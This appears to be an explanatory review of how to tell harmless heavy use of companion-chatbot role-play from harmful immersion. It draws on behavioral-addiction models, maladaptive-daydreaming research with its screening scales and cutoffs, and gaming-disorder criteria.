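# Recognizing harmful immersion in long-running relationships with AI chatbots

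## Immersion, escapism and the line between heavy use and harm

A companion chatbot is a conversational AI system that someone uses as a friend, partner, confidant or fictional character, whether or not its maker built it for that. Character.AI and Replika are examples, and some people use general assistants such as ChatGPT the same way. Much of the conversation is role-play, in which the user and the chatbot speak as characters in a story. Most people who do this come to no evident harm. Some lose sleep, fall behind at work or school and see less of other people, but they are hard to identify.

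Two hypothetical users, Nadia and Paul, each spend three hours a night in a fantasy story with a chatbot. Nadia does this instead of watching television. She logs off at eleven, sleeps, goes to work and sees friends at the weekend. Paul has deleted and reinstalled the app four times, and he is losing sleep and missing morning classes because the story runs until three in the morning. Although they spend the same amount of time, they differ in whether they can stop and in what the chatbot replaces. A two-hour daily limit would interrupt a harmless hobby for Nadia, and it would do little for Paul if he used his two hours between one and three.

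Paul and Nadia are both immersed. Immersion is absorbed attention to a story, game or conversation, with reduced awareness of one's surroundings, as when reading a novel. It is harmful when a person has trouble controlling it and it causes distress or damages sleep, work, study or relationships. Paul, unlike Nadia, also has what clinicians call functional impairment, which is damage to a person's ability to work, study, care for themselves or keep up relationships.

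Escapism is a motive for using an activity: to get away from unpleasant circumstances, thoughts or feelings. Either user could have this motive. Nadia, for example, may be getting away from a dull job. So the people running a service couldn't tell which user was in trouble just from knowing why each one logs on.

Emotional attachment isn't enough to show harm either. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) treat affection for a chatbot and regular use of it for comfort as unproblematic in themselves. They call emotional reliance overreliance only when it becomes compulsive, crowds out other sources of support or reduces the person's autonomy, and they don't set the threshold by amount. They also set aside 41 of 155 donated chat transcripts that consisted only of storytelling, because a line spoken in character may not express what the user feels. If Paul's knight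 begs a companion not to leave him, for example, Paul may not feel that way himself.

### The six components of behavioral addiction

Researchers who want a firmer criterion than hours of use often start from a list by the psychologist Mark Griffiths. In *Is “Loss of Control” Always a Consequence of Addiction?* (2013), Griffiths names six components and counts any behavior that shows all six as an addiction. In *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025), Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues applied the list to 318 posts on Character.AI's Reddit forum by users who gave their age as 13 to 17. The examples below come from those posts.

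| Component | Meaning | Example from a teenager's post |
|---|---|---|
| Salience | The activity becomes the most important thing in the person's life and dominates thoughts, cravings and behavior | For months the user has regarded a character as a girlfriend and thinks about her all day |
| Mood modification | The person uses the activity for a "high", or to feel calm or numb | The user has bots give comfort and say that they believe in the user |
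| Tolerance | The person needs more and more of the activity for the same effect | Occasional use became daily use as depression set in |
| Withdrawal | Unpleasant feelings or physical effects follow when the person cannot do it | The user feels anxious whenever offline and misses the bot |
| Conflict | The activity clashes with other people, with other pursuits or with the person's own wishes | The user spends school breaks and lunch on the app and has skipped classes for it |
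| Relapse | The person returns to the old pattern after a period of control | The user has deleted the app countless times and reinstalls it when feeling low |

The posts include recognizable examples of each component in chatbot use. They can't be used to estimate how common each component is, because the search selected posts containing words such as "addict", "obsess" and "unhealthy".

The fit is also looser than the table suggests. Namvarpour and colleagues classify one teenager's report of 89 hours of screen time in a week as tolerance, but tolerance means that use grows over time, which one week's total can't show. Studies also classify attachment differently. Namvarpour and colleagues count it as salience, whereas *Frictionless Love* (Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which started from 248,830 Reddit posts about AI companions, renames the tolerance component "attachment to chatbot".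 Attachment doesn't require growing use, since a person can be fond of one character for a year while chatting with it for a steady half hour a day. Two studies that both report tolerance may therefore be measuring different things.

### The objection from over-diagnosis

Suppose Nadia plans the next chapter on the bus, finds the story relaxing, has gone from one hour a night to three since spring, and gets irritable when the site is down. She arguably meets four of the six components, even though nothing in her life has gone wrong.

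In *Are we overpathologizing everyday life?*, Billieux, Schimmenti and colleagues (2015) argued more generally that researchers who take addiction criteria as given, and then look for people who match them, can keep discovering new addictions without limit. Short questionnaires make this easy. *Salience and tolerance are not indicators of problematic social media use* describes a "plethora" of them, typically with six items, that grew out of the components model.

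The usual reply is to require more than symptoms. Kardefelt-Winther, Heeren and colleagues (2017) proposed a definition in *How can we conceptualize behavioural addiction without pathologizing common behaviours?*, and Billieux, van Rooij and colleagues (2017) refined it in *Behavioural addiction open definition 2.0*. The definition requires significant and persistent functional impairment. It excludes hobbies and passions that the person largely controls, however much time they take, and temporary coping of the kind anyone might show after a loss. Someone who talks to a chatbot every evening for a month after a breakup would fall outside it. Billieux, van Rooij and colleagues also doubted that tolerance and withdrawal mean much where no drug is involved. People who are simply enthusiastic about an activity want to do more of it and are reluctant to give it up, too. Griffiths disagreed, and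 held that studies and clinical work had demonstrated both tolerance and withdrawal in gambling and video gaming.

A large dataset partly supports the skeptics. Maurage, Billieux and colleagues (2026), in *Addictive use of social media scales are not necessarily measuring problematic behavior*, reanalyzed questionnaires from 190,335 students in 40 countries, with an average age of thirteen and a half. In most regions, salience and tolerance separated statistically from the other signs and had almost no connection with psychological problems, poor sleep or low life satisfaction. The other signs were only weakly connected with these problems, so dropping salience and tolerance would improve the questionnaire but not make it good at identifying unhappy teenagers. The data concern social media in 2017, and chatbots may differ. Still, the result raises doubts about chatbot research that counts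 salience as a symptom. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, found salience in 109 of the 197 Reddit entries that described any symptoms. Conflict, a much better sign of trouble, appeared in 63, though in the teenagers' posts that Namvarpour and colleagues read, conflict was the most common symptom and salience the second most common.

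Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming “AIholic”*, applied the objection directly to chatbots. They counted at least four scales of ChatGPT addiction, all modeled on substance use disorders and built without solid evidence of impaired control, distress, negative consequences and functional impairment. Shen and colleagues offer their Reddit accounts as an answer, which include neglected schoolwork and failed attempts to quit. These accounts are good reason to think that people like Paul exist, but they don't establish that such use is a disorder. Vasiliu (2026), in *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*, reviews the subject without treating it as an established diagnosis.

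The stricter standard also has problems, the first of which is loss of control. Griffiths treats it as part of conflict rather than as a separate requirement, because some workaholics never try to work less, and so never fail to, but happily keep working while their marriages break up. He suggests "loss of prudence" as a better description. If Paul skipped classes but had never wanted to stop, it would be unclear whether he had lost control or was making a bad choice that was his to make. Griffiths speculates that loss of control is more common among people who use an activity to escape other problems than among people who simply love it, but he says this needs testing.

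Excessive involvement also may not last. According to *Concordance between gambling disorder, alcohol use disorder, and other behavioural addictions*, the field lacks rigorous data tracking either stability or impairment over time, and one five-year study found that excessive involvement was often transient. This is a reason to avoid early diagnosis, but less of a reason to ignore the problem, since a student who loses a term to a chatbot has been harmed even if they later drift away from it. The term "harmful immersion" covers such cases without naming a disease. It requires trouble with control together with distress or damage.

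### Daydreams, games and chatbots

Research on chatbot role-play is new, so much of the useful evidence comes from older research on maladaptive daydreaming and gaming disorder. Maladaptive daydreaming is a proposed disorder of compulsive, vivid, story-like fantasizing that causes distress or impairs daily life. Gaming disorder is the World Health Organization's diagnosis for people who struggle to control their gaming, increasingly put it ahead of other activities, and continue despite harm.

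Daydreaming is the closer match to chatbot role-play in content. Compulsive daydreamers and chatbot role-players both follow characters through a long private story, often to feel better and often with themselves in a flattering part. Pietkiewicz, Hełka and Tomalski (2025) argue in *Introducing the addictive daydreaming scale* that many maladaptive daydreamers report the six components on Griffiths's list. Some people do both. Shen and colleagues class 125 of their Reddit entries as escapist role-play and note maladaptive daydreaming as a background factor in 22 entries. One writer with a long-standing maladaptive daydreaming problem found a Character.AI bot modeled on a public figure who already featured in the fantasies, and said the app made the daydreaming far more intense.

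Unlike a daydreamer, who has to invent every line, a chatbot user gets half the dialogue written for them. Shen and colleagues think this is central to the appeal of chatbots, since the user has a practically limitless choice of stories and can adjust everything with almost no effort. One of the teenagers in Namvarpour and colleagues' sample liked being able to make stories without having to write them all. The daydreamer is worse off in another way, because Paul can delete the app but a daydreamer can't remove their imagination.

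Games are closer in form to chatbot role-play. They run on a screen, respond to what the player does, and belong to companies whose designers may want to hold attention. But games have rules, goals and often other players, and they offer stopping points, such as when a match or level ends or teammates go to bed. Teammates can also press a player to stay on, but they are human company, which makes it harder to judge whether a heavy player is isolated. Role-play with a chatbot usually has no score, no natural finish and nobody else present. A solo story game is more similar, though its writers decided most of the plot in advance.

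A chatbot answers at once and adapts to what the user writes. Nguyen and colleagues describe how current systems can also draw on past conversations and stored memory to keep a relationship continuous. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* lists personalization, immediate replies and continuous engagement as ways in which problematic AI use may differ from older digital habits, but this list does not show how much each feature adds to the risk.

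A companion also belongs to a company. Agarwal and colleagues point out that platform incentives and design choices that users cannot see shape what a companion says. The company can also change the companion overnight. Some of the teenagers grieved over deleted characters, and one quit when the filters began blocking hugs. The company can also keep the chats, which gives users another reason to stay. Shen and colleagues quote a message that Character.AI showed in 2025 to people deleting their accounts, warning that they would lose their chats, their memories and "the love that we shared". Stored chats also give the company a word-for-word record that it could search for signs of harm, which no clinician has ever had for a daydream.

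### Screening terms and the number of users

Any such search will make mistakes, and three terms help describe them. Sensitivity is the share of affected people whom a test flags, and specificity is the share of unaffected people whom it does not flag. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the condition. A rule that flagged everyone who spent three hours a night in role-play would flag Paul, which raises its sensitivity, but also Nadia, which lowers its specificity. Positive predictive value depends on how rare the condition is as well as on the test. If people like Nadia far outnumber people like Paul, even an accurate test can flag more unaffected people than affected ones.

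Questionnaires have the same problem. A person who scores above a screening cutoff is suspected, but not shown, to have a disorder. Pietkiewicz and colleagues cite a community survey of 1,023 people in Israel in which 4.2 percent scored above the cutoff for maladaptive daydreaming. After clinical interviews, the estimate fell to about 2.5 percent.

Nobody has a comparable figure for harmful immersion in chatbots, but surveys estimate the size of the group in which a service would look for it. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reports that in February 2026, 10 percent of US adults said they ever used chatbots for emotional support or advice, and 4 percent for companionship. Among teenagers, Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* reports that 12 percent had used them for emotional support or advice and 16 percent for casual conversation,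 based on a survey of 1,458 people aged 13 to 17 in autumn 2025. The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) at Elon University used a broader definition, any use for social, emotional or personal purposes, and found a higher share, 27 percent of American adults who use the internet. The Pew figures include anyone who has ever used a chatbot in these ways, so a person who once asked for advice after a bad day counts the same as one who talks to a chatbot partner every night.

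## Clinical studies of compulsive daydreaming

The Pew figures can't show how many chatbot users are in Paul's position, because finding that out takes interviews. Psychologists who study compulsive daydreaming have done such interviews, written diagnostic criteria, and checked questionnaires against those criteria. The field is small, and a few overlapping teams have produced most of the work. A chatbot service could easily repeat some of the field's errors.

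### From six patients to an online community

Eli Somer, a therapist and researcher at the University of Haifa, coined the term maladaptive daydreaming and defined it in *Maladaptive Daydreaming* (2002) as extensive fantasizing that replaces human contact or interferes with study, work or relationships. He described six patients from his trauma practice who fit the definition. At their worst they daydreamed for four to eight hours a day, and they had started between the ages of five and sixteen. Five of the six had no friends or partner, and five were doing badly at work.

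Some of these fantasies served the same purpose as a companion chatbot. One man imagined a girlfriend watching a film with him and talking about it. Another carried on an imagined relationship for years after a woman rejected him. A woman who felt too awkward to start conversations brought people she wanted to know into her daydreams, where she could have the last word in arguments. Five of the six also reported violent plots, such as guerrilla battles, but didn't describe the violence as upsetting, so violent content was poor evidence of distress, at least in this group.

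Six patients from a trauma practice can't represent daydreamers in general. All six had painful childhoods, with experiences ranging from violent quarrels between parents to sexual abuse. Four had a dissociative disorder, which disrupts how awareness, memory and identity normally fit together. People who see a trauma therapist often have such histories, whether or not they daydream compulsively.

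Other researchers took little notice at first. According to RNZ (2016), New Zealand's public broadcaster, Somer had already dropped the subject when hundreds of people began emailing him. They had found his paper by searching online for phrases like "intense fantasies", and they told him that their doctors and psychologists had dismissed them. Such people went on to form large online forums, and most later studies have recruited participants from them.

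Compulsive daydreamers give similar accounts. In *Maladaptive Daydreaming*, Somer, Soffer-Dudek and colleagues (2017) describe plots like soap operas that run for years, with characters who age at a normal rate. Some plots involve alternative families, and others have medieval or science-fiction settings. Many daydreamers play an idealized version of themselves and become attached to the other characters. Music or repetitive movement, such as pacing and rocking, starts a session or keeps it going. Some people mouth the dialogue or gesture, and hide this out of shame.

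Many have also tried to stop and failed. Bigelsen and Schupak asked daydreamers in 2011 why the habit distressed them, and a quarter described a compulsive addiction that left them irritable, anxious or even ill when they held back. Somer and colleagues quote another daydreamer who compared it to being able to choose the drug but not the dose.

People who daydream compulsively typically know throughout that the story is invented. This distinguishes them from people with delusions, and also from many "fantasy-prone" people, an older category in personality research that includes some confusion between fantasy and reality. But knowing that the story is invented doesn't protect them from the compulsion. Paul, likewise, may know exactly what he is talking to and still be unable to stop.

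### The proposed criteria

Somer and colleagues published the first formal criteria in 2017. A person had to become intensely absorbed in vivid daydreams, show at least one of seven further features, and suffer significant distress or impairment. A group of 29 researchers and clinicians proposed stricter criteria in the British Journal of Psychiatry, in *Maladaptive daydreaming should be included as a dissociative disorder in psychiatric manuals* (Soffer-Dudek, Somer and colleagues, 2025). They kept the required core but called for at least two of five further features and set a minimum amount of time.

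| | 2017 criteria | 2025 criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Intense absorption in vivid fantasy | Required | Required |
| Repetitive movement | Counts | Counts, as do facial gestures, whispered dialogue and acting out the plot |
| Daydreaming to cope | Counts if the person often daydreams when distressed or bored | Counts if it brings short-term relief from painful feelings; boredom dropped |
| Annoyance when unable to daydream or when interrupted | Counts | Counts |
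| Repeated failed attempts to stop or cut back | Counts | Counts |
| Preference for daydreaming | Counts if the person would rather daydream than do chores, study, work or socialize | Counts if the person prefers the fantasy to real life or feels more attached to it |
| Music as a trigger or aid | Counts | Dropped |
| More daydreaming when alone | Counts | Dropped |
| Further features needed | One | Two |
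| Time | A six-month period, with no daily minimum | At least 30 minutes an episode and an hour a day, on most days for six months |
| Distress or impairment | Required | Required |

Both versions also exclude cases that a drug, a medical condition or another disorder explains better. A case is mild if it mainly involves distress, moderate if it affects one area of life, such as work, and severe if it affects more than one.

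Soffer-Dudek and colleagues dropped music, boredom and being alone because these accompany ordinary daydreaming too. The same reasoning applies to any list of warning signs. Suppose that 90 percent of compulsive daydreamers daydream more when alone, but so do 80 percent of everyone else. Daydreaming more when alone is then almost no evidence of compulsive daydreaming. Similar signs in chatbot use include chatting alone, when bored or with music on, and preferring it to chores. Nadia would show all of them. Repeated failed attempts to quit are better evidence because they should be much rarer among people who are fine, even though fewer people in trouble will show them.

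Soffer-Dudek and colleagues borrowed the daily hour from the criteria for obsessive-compulsive disorder and added the half-hour minimum to avoid diagnosing people who drift off for a few minutes now and then. Meeting both minimums isn't a symptom, so they work differently from a usage limit. If the criteria covered chatbot stories, Nadia's three hours would easily meet both, and her relief after a dull day and her irritation when the site is down could count as two of the five features. She still wouldn't qualify for the diagnosis, because she has neither distress nor impairment.

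Trouble with control, however, is optional. The core criterion is fantasizing that is "persistent or compulsive", and failed attempts to stop are only one of the five features. Someone who prefers the fantasy, gets relief from it and feels wretched about the wasted hours could meet the criteria without ever having tried to quit. The definition of harmful immersion is narrower in this respect because it always requires trouble with control.

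None of these criteria are official, because the diagnostic manuals still don't list the condition (*Dissociative experiences and self-reported interoceptive traits in maladaptive daydreamers*, 2026). Soffer-Dudek and colleagues themselves call the new criteria somewhat arbitrary, and researchers have measured agreement between interviewers only for the old ones.

### The interview, the MDS-16 and a corrected cutoff

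To test the 2017 criteria, Somer and colleagues turned them into a structured interview, in which a clinician asks fixed questions and then follows up on the answers. They recruited 31 people who reported the problem, mostly through online daydreaming communities, and asked each to bring someone of the same sex and similar age who didn't have it. Two clinicians separately interviewed all 62 people over the internet without knowing who belonged to which group. Their judgments agreed well with each other and with the initial screening question. Kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.63 to 0.84 across these comparisons.

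This was a fairly easy test, though, because people who have joined a forum about their daydreaming differ a great deal from acquaintances chosen for not having the problem. Clinicians see people who fall between these two groups.

The cutoff for the field's main questionnaire, the 16-item Maladaptive Daydreaming Scale (MDS-16), comes from data on the same 62 people. The items cover the yearning to daydream, impairment, movement and music. Respondents answer each one on an eleven-point scale from 0 to 100 percent, where 0 means, for example, "never" or "no distress" and 100 means "extremely frequent" or "extreme distress". The score is the average of the answers.

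The score is an average of 16 items, so it can hide how impaired a person is, which matters most. Answering 80 on any eight items and 0 on the other eight gives a score of 40. Someone who longs to daydream, paces the room and always has music on can therefore score high with little impairment. The scale also still includes music, which the 2025 criteria dropped.

Somer and colleagues originally recommended a cutoff of 50, but the correct cutoff is 40. In *Corrigendum for “Maladaptive Daydreaming”* (2025), Soffer-Dudek explained that the survey platform had automatically changed the scaling of the answers and that the researchers had overlooked it. In the original sample, the cutoff of 40 still produced no false positives and missed fewer people. In an Israeli community sample of 383 people, using 40 instead of 50 doubles the number who reach the cutoff, from 8 to 16. Cutoffs in validated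 translations range from 25 to 63, so one version's cutoff can't simply be applied to another.

### A prevalence estimate that rests on fifteen interviews

The Israeli estimate of 2.5 percent comes from *Maladaptive Daydreaming* (Soffer-Dudek and Theodor-Katz, 2022), a study of how common the condition is among people who hadn't volunteered because of it. The researchers gave the MDS-16 to 383 Jewish adults from an online survey panel and 640 first-year psychology students, in three separate groups. In the community sample, 4.2 percent scored above the cutoff, and in the student groups the share ranged from 5.5 to 8.0 percent. Age probably explains the gap, since 8.5 percent of community members aged 18 to 30 passed the cutoff, compared with about 2 percent of the older ones.

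They then invited everyone in two of the groups who had passed the cutoff, 24 students in all, to a clinical interview. Fifteen came, and nine of them (60 percent) met the 2017 criteria. Of the other six, three had vivid, absorbing daydreams that did them no harm, one was ruminating, one had a wandering mind and one had recovered. Among those who passed the cutoff, a higher score didn't reliably mean a worse problem. One student who scored 57.5 had no distress or impairment, while another who scored 40.6 met the criteria.

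Taking 60 percent of 4.2 percent gives 2.5 percent, the figure that later papers usually cite for the general population. But the researchers interviewed nobody from the community sample, so the calculation assumes that its high scorers resemble the students. The 60 percent is also imprecise because it represents nine out of only fifteen people interviewed. A 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 36 to 80 percent, which would put the estimate anywhere between 1.5 and 3.4 percent, and the small number of community members who passed the cutoff adds more uncertainty. The researchers also interviewed nobody below the cutoff, so the estimate leaves out everyone the questionnaire missed.

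Even so, 2.5 percent is more believable than the figures from questionnaires alone. Pietkiewicz and colleagues, who developed a rival scale, mention an Italian online survey during the COVID-19 lockdown in which 17.2 percent of 6,277 people probably had the condition. They also mention a Sudanese survey in which about a third of medical students reported matching symptoms. Many of those students were probably answering yes to questions about something milder, since it's hard to believe that a third of any country's medical students have a disorder that wrecks their studies.

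One interviewee in Israel thought each daydream took only a few minutes, then timed them and found they could last an hour and a half. Daydreaming researchers depend on people's own estimates like this one, whereas a chatbot company records when every message was sent.

### Errors in people with ADHD and in trauma patients

The students who did not meet the criteria suggest that the questionnaire can go wrong when people read "daydreaming" as any kind of distraction. This misreading should matter most for people with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Theodor-Katz and Soffer-Dudek (2025), in *Differential diagnosis between maladaptive daydreaming and ADHD*, interviewed 156 adults to assess them for both conditions. Of these, 49 had maladaptive daydreaming only, 38 had ADHD only, 34 had both and 35 had neither.

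The MDS-16 was excellent among people without ADHD, with a sensitivity of 96 percent and a specificity of 94 percent. It did badly among people with ADHD. It caught 74 percent of those who also had maladaptive daydreaming, but about half of those who didn't have it also scored above the cutoff (the paper gives figures from 47 to 55 percent). Raising the cutoff didn't help, because no score gave both adequate sensitivity and specificity.

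In an earlier study by the same team, about a fifth of people with ADHD had maladaptive daydreaming. At that rate, among 100 people with ADHD, the questionnaire would flag about 15 of the 20 who have the condition and about 44 of the 80 who don't. Only about one in four of the people flagged would have it. The questionnaire also flags too many autistic people. Theodor-Katz and Soffer-Dudek cite a sample in which 43 percent passed the cutoff but only a fifth met the criteria at interview.

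The researchers tried to improve the screening by adding a question about what usually distracts the person: worrying, planning, fantasizing about imaginative events, gazing blankly or something else. Requiring people to pass the cutoff and also choose fantasizing reduced false positives from 21 to 6, but it also reduced correct identifications by 38 percent. A six-item measure of how vivid, story-like and unrealistic the daydreams were had a smaller effect on both, reducing false positives to 11 and correct identifications by 20 percent.

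The interviewers could ask about time, which wasn't possible with the questionnaires. They asked how long each episode lasted and, if a person daydreamed mostly in bed, why. Some did it to fall asleep, which may be healthy. Others had been waiting all day for an hour when nobody would interrupt them. A record of when people daydreamed wouldn't distinguish the two habits, and the same problem would arise with a record showing that someone opens a chatbot app every night at eleven.

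One person did most of the study's interviews, and the interviewers knew which forum each participant had come from, which could have swayed their judgment. Still, the drop in accuracy suggests that a detector trained to tell self-described chatbot addicts from contented casual users may look nearly perfect and then fail on people who are merely distractible, lonely or enthusiastic.

The questionnaire can also miss people. Pietkiewicz and colleagues point to a study of 100 inpatients at a psychiatric hospital's trauma program, 49 of whom met the criteria in the structured interview. About half of those 49 scored below the recommended cutoff on the questionnaire. That study used the mistaken cutoff of 50. The corrected cutoff would have caught more of them, but it would still have missed the ten who scored below 35. The way the interview was conducted may explain part of the mismatch. Interviewers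 read the questions aloud and made no judgments of their own, whereas clinicians in the 2017 study had the final say on distress and impairment. Patients with severe trauma have a lot of both, and without careful follow-up it is hard to tell how much of it comes from daydreaming.

### The Addictive Daydreaming Scale

Pietkiewicz and colleagues based their questionnaire, the Addictive Daydreaming Scale, on the idea that compulsive daydreaming is a behavioral addiction. They wrote 22 statements and asked 14 psychologists, psychiatrists and psychotherapists to rate how closely each one related to the core criteria for addictive daydreaming, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("extremely"). The table shows the five highest-rated statements and a selection of the others.

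| What the statement describes | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Fantasizing kept the person from completing important tasks | 4.93 |
| Daydreaming got out of control and was hard to stop | 4.86 |
| The person preferred the inner world to making friends or socializing | 4.86 |
| The person couldn't resist the fantasy despite trying to focus on something else | 4.79 |
| The person escaped into fantasy instead of taking up challenges | 4.79 |
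| The person spent a lot of time, even several hours, imagining stories | 4.21 |
| Fantasies made the person feel better | 3.21 |
| Fantasies brought excitement or a sense of triumph | 3.07 |
| The person enjoyed imagining things that hadn't happened | 2.93 |

The experts ranked missed tasks and lost control highest, hours spent in the middle, and pleasure lowest. This ranking fits the 2025 criteria and the case of Nadia, who enjoys herself for three hours a night. But it isn't independent evidence, because the experts had just read a definition built on impaired control, growing priority and continuation despite harm, and were bound to favor statements that matched it.

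Respondents rate how often each statement on the scale was true in the past month, from 0 (not at all) to 5 (every day). The 20-item version has a cutoff of 42 out of 100. The five-item version uses the top-rated statements and has a cutoff of 8 out of 25.

Pietkiewicz and colleagues set these cutoffs using a single question about how much daydreaming harmed the person's work or private life. Of 369 people, 70 answered "a lot" or "extremely". The short version flagged 58 of these 70, but also 81 of the other 299, so fewer than half of the people it flagged had reported serious harm. A much stricter cutoff of 20 flagged only 3 of the 299, but only 17 of the 70. No clinician interviewed the participants, so for now the cutoffs mainly predict self-reported harm. The invitation also described daydreaming as a way of coping, which may have attracted keen fantasizers.

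### Dissociation or addiction?

Soffer-Dudek and colleagues want diagnostic manuals to list maladaptive daydreaming among the dissociative disorders. They argue that a person who paces in circles while imagining a battle is detached from their surroundings and, in a way, from their own body. Many daydreamers feel that they lead two parallel lives and that their ideal self in the story conflicts with their everyday self. The condition also seems common among people with severe dissociation, and people who score high for one tend to score high for the other.

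Pietkiewicz and colleagues reply that absorption accompanies maladaptive daydreaming, but that the harm comes from a rewarding activity the person can't limit. In depersonalization disorder, by contrast, feeling detached is itself what the patient suffers from. They propose criteria modeled on those for gaming disorder. They add that people with anxiety, depression or a history of trauma also score high on dissociation questionnaires, so high scores among daydreamers are weak evidence of a dissociative disorder.

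Researchers have also compared how often the condition occurs in different groups of patients. In *Maladaptive Daydreaming among patients with Dissociative Identity Disorder*, Soffer-Dudek, Aquarone and Somer (2025) looked for it in 67 people with the most severe dissociative disorder, in which a person has separate identities, and 25 percent met the criteria. Among 51 patients with narcissistic personality disorder, which isn't a dissociative disorder, the share was 66 percent. The difference may be real, which would support Pietkiewicz's side, but it's probably smaller than it looks, because the 25 percent comes from clinical interviews and the 66 percent from people passing a questionnaire cutoff. In Israel, 40 percent of the people who passed such a cutoff and came to an interview turned out not to have the condition.

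Soffer-Dudek and colleagues argue against calling compulsive daydreaming an addiction on the grounds that it doesn't necessarily involve tolerance, whereas gamblers often need bigger stakes to get the same thrill. That would be a good objection if tolerance were essential to addiction, but Billieux and others doubt that tolerance means much even for behaviors that researchers routinely call addictive.

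The two sides are closer than their labels suggest. Pietkiewicz signed the 2025 position paper, which describes the condition as addictive and concedes that one could also class it as a behavioral addiction, a relative of obsessive-compulsive disorder or a kind of ADHD. Its signatories describe themselves as a large share of the leaders in dissociation research, so their choice of category isn't surprising.

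The dispute still affects which signs to look for. On the dissociative view, the telling signs are losing track of time, not responding to people in the room and feeling unreal afterward. A chatbot company can't see these unless the user mentions them. The addiction model emphasizes signs such as failed attempts to stop and a growing share of the day spent daydreaming or chatting, which can leave traces in an account's history. This makes the addiction model easier for a company to use, but it isn't evidence that the model is correct.

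### Overlap with other disorders

Maladaptive daydreaming usually occurs alongside other disorders. Of 39 maladaptive daydreamers given full psychiatric interviews in one study, almost 77 percent met the criteria for ADHD, according to Theodor-Katz and Soffer-Dudek. Sándor, Bugán and colleagues (2023), in *Childhood traumatization and dissociative experiences among maladaptive and normal daydreamers*, report that 54 percent of the same group had obsessive-compulsive disorder or a related condition. Many of those with ADHD said that the daydreaming caused their inattention. If they were right, some of them did not have ADHD as a separate problem.

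The broadest evidence on how maladaptive daydreaming overlaps with other conditions comes from a meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier studies. *Maladaptive Daydreaming and Psychopathology* (Somer, Herscu and colleagues, 2025, International Journal of Psychology) combined 40 studies with 24,977 participants. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, maladaptive daydreaming correlated with dissociation at 0.45, depression at 0.43, anxiety at 0.39, ADHD at 0.31 and obsessive-compulsive disorder at 0.30. These links are moderate. A correlation of 0.43 means that differences in one measure account for less than a fifth of the differences in the other. The correlations with dissociation and depression are nearly equal, so they do little to settle the dispute over how to classify maladaptive daydreaming.

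Traumatic experiences had one of the weakest correlations with maladaptive daydreaming, at 0.20. All six of Somer's original patients had suffered in childhood, but he had found them in a trauma practice, and the pooled data suggest that many compulsive daydreamers have no such history. Problematic internet use and an unhealthy fixation on celebrities, which are closer to chatbot use, each correlated with maladaptive daydreaming at 0.40, though only two studies measured the first and four measured the second.

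Results varied widely around these averages. For depression, almost all of the variation reflected real differences between studies rather than chance, and the confidence interval ran from 0.08 (almost no relationship) to 0.69 (a strong one). Most studies measured people only once and relied on questionnaires, and the review covered only papers in English. The MDS-16 also asks directly about distress and impairment. People who are miserable tend to score higher both on such questions and on depression questionnaires, which would produce some correlation even if daydreaming did no harm.

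Maladaptive daydreaming would correlate with depression and anxiety even if it were just a way for depressed and anxious people to feel better. Its overlap with other disorders is therefore not strong support for treating it as a separate disorder, though Somer, Herscu and colleagues take it that way because recognized disorders also tend to occur together. Evidence about whether the daydreaming or the distress comes first is more useful. Soffer-Dudek and colleagues cite a daily-diary study and a one-year follow-up to argue that daydreaming makes distress worse. They also cite a trial in which treatment aimed at the daydreaming itself helped.

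The psychologist Jonathan Raskin, quoted by Somer, Herscu and colleagues, sees the idea as "the 'DSM-ing' of everyday life", a reference to the American diagnostic manual. Soffer-Dudek replied that in one of her studies almost half of the maladaptive daydreamers were unemployed and over a quarter had attempted suicide. But those participants had identified themselves as sufferers, and people with the most severe problems may be the most likely to do so. The Israeli students are better evidence against Raskin's view because they had signed up for a general study in return for course credit. Of the nine who met the criteria, seven had severe cases, with damage in more than one area of their lives.

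## Survey studies of escapist game play

Compulsive gaming, unlike compulsive daydreaming, has an official diagnosis. Researchers have also asked tens of thousands of players why they play, so gaming offers the most evidence on whether escapism is a sign of harm. Most of this evidence comes from questionnaires that people filled in once, which can show that escapism and harm are correlated but not which comes first.

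### Two sets of criteria

The World Health Organization (WHO) included gaming disorder in the eleventh revision of its International Classification of Diseases. According to WHO's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a diagnosis requires three signs (impaired control, growing priority over other activities and continuation despite harm) and significant impairment, for example at home, school or work. The pattern would normally have been evident for at least 12 months.

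The American Psychiatric Association lists "internet gaming disorder" in its manual, the DSM-5, only as a condition for further study. Diagnosis requires at least five of its nine criteria, whereas the WHO requires all of its own. *Coping, escapism, and fantasy motives and depression symptoms* (Bäcklund, Eriksson Sörman and colleagues, 2025) compares the two sets.

| Criterion | DSM-5 | WHO |
|---|---|---|
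| Preoccupation with gaming | Yes | No |
| Withdrawal symptoms when gaming is reduced or stopped | Yes | No |
| Tolerance (needing more and more time gaming) | Yes | No |
| Impaired control | Yes | Yes |
| Increased priority of gaming and loss of other interests | Yes | Yes |
| Continued gaming despite negative consequences | Yes | Yes |
| Deceiving others about the amount of gaming | Yes | No |
| Gaming to escape or relieve a negative mood | Yes | No |
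| Significant impairment, such as a lost job or relationship | Yes | Yes |

Under the five-of-nine rule, two players with the same diagnosis may have only one symptom in common. If the DSM-5 criteria covered chatbots, someone like Nadia could also be diagnosed, even though she would meet none of the WHO's criteria. She would arguably meet four of the DSM-5 criteria (preoccupation, withdrawal, tolerance and escape), and a small lie to a friend about how she spends her evenings would make five.

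Bäcklund, Eriksson Sörman and colleagues conclude that several of the DSM-5 criteria may classify normal gaming as a disorder. They cite a study in which international experts judged some of these criteria less relevant to diagnosis than the WHO's. They also cite critical reviews of two of them, tolerance and gaming to improve one's mood.

### The IGDS9-SF and its cutoff

The Internet Gaming Disorder Scale–Short Form (IGDS9-SF) has nine questions, one for each DSM-5 criterion. Players rate how often each criterion applied to them over the past 12 months, from 1 ("never") to 5 ("very often"), so totals run from 9 to 45. Researchers usually class a player who scores 36 or more as disordered.

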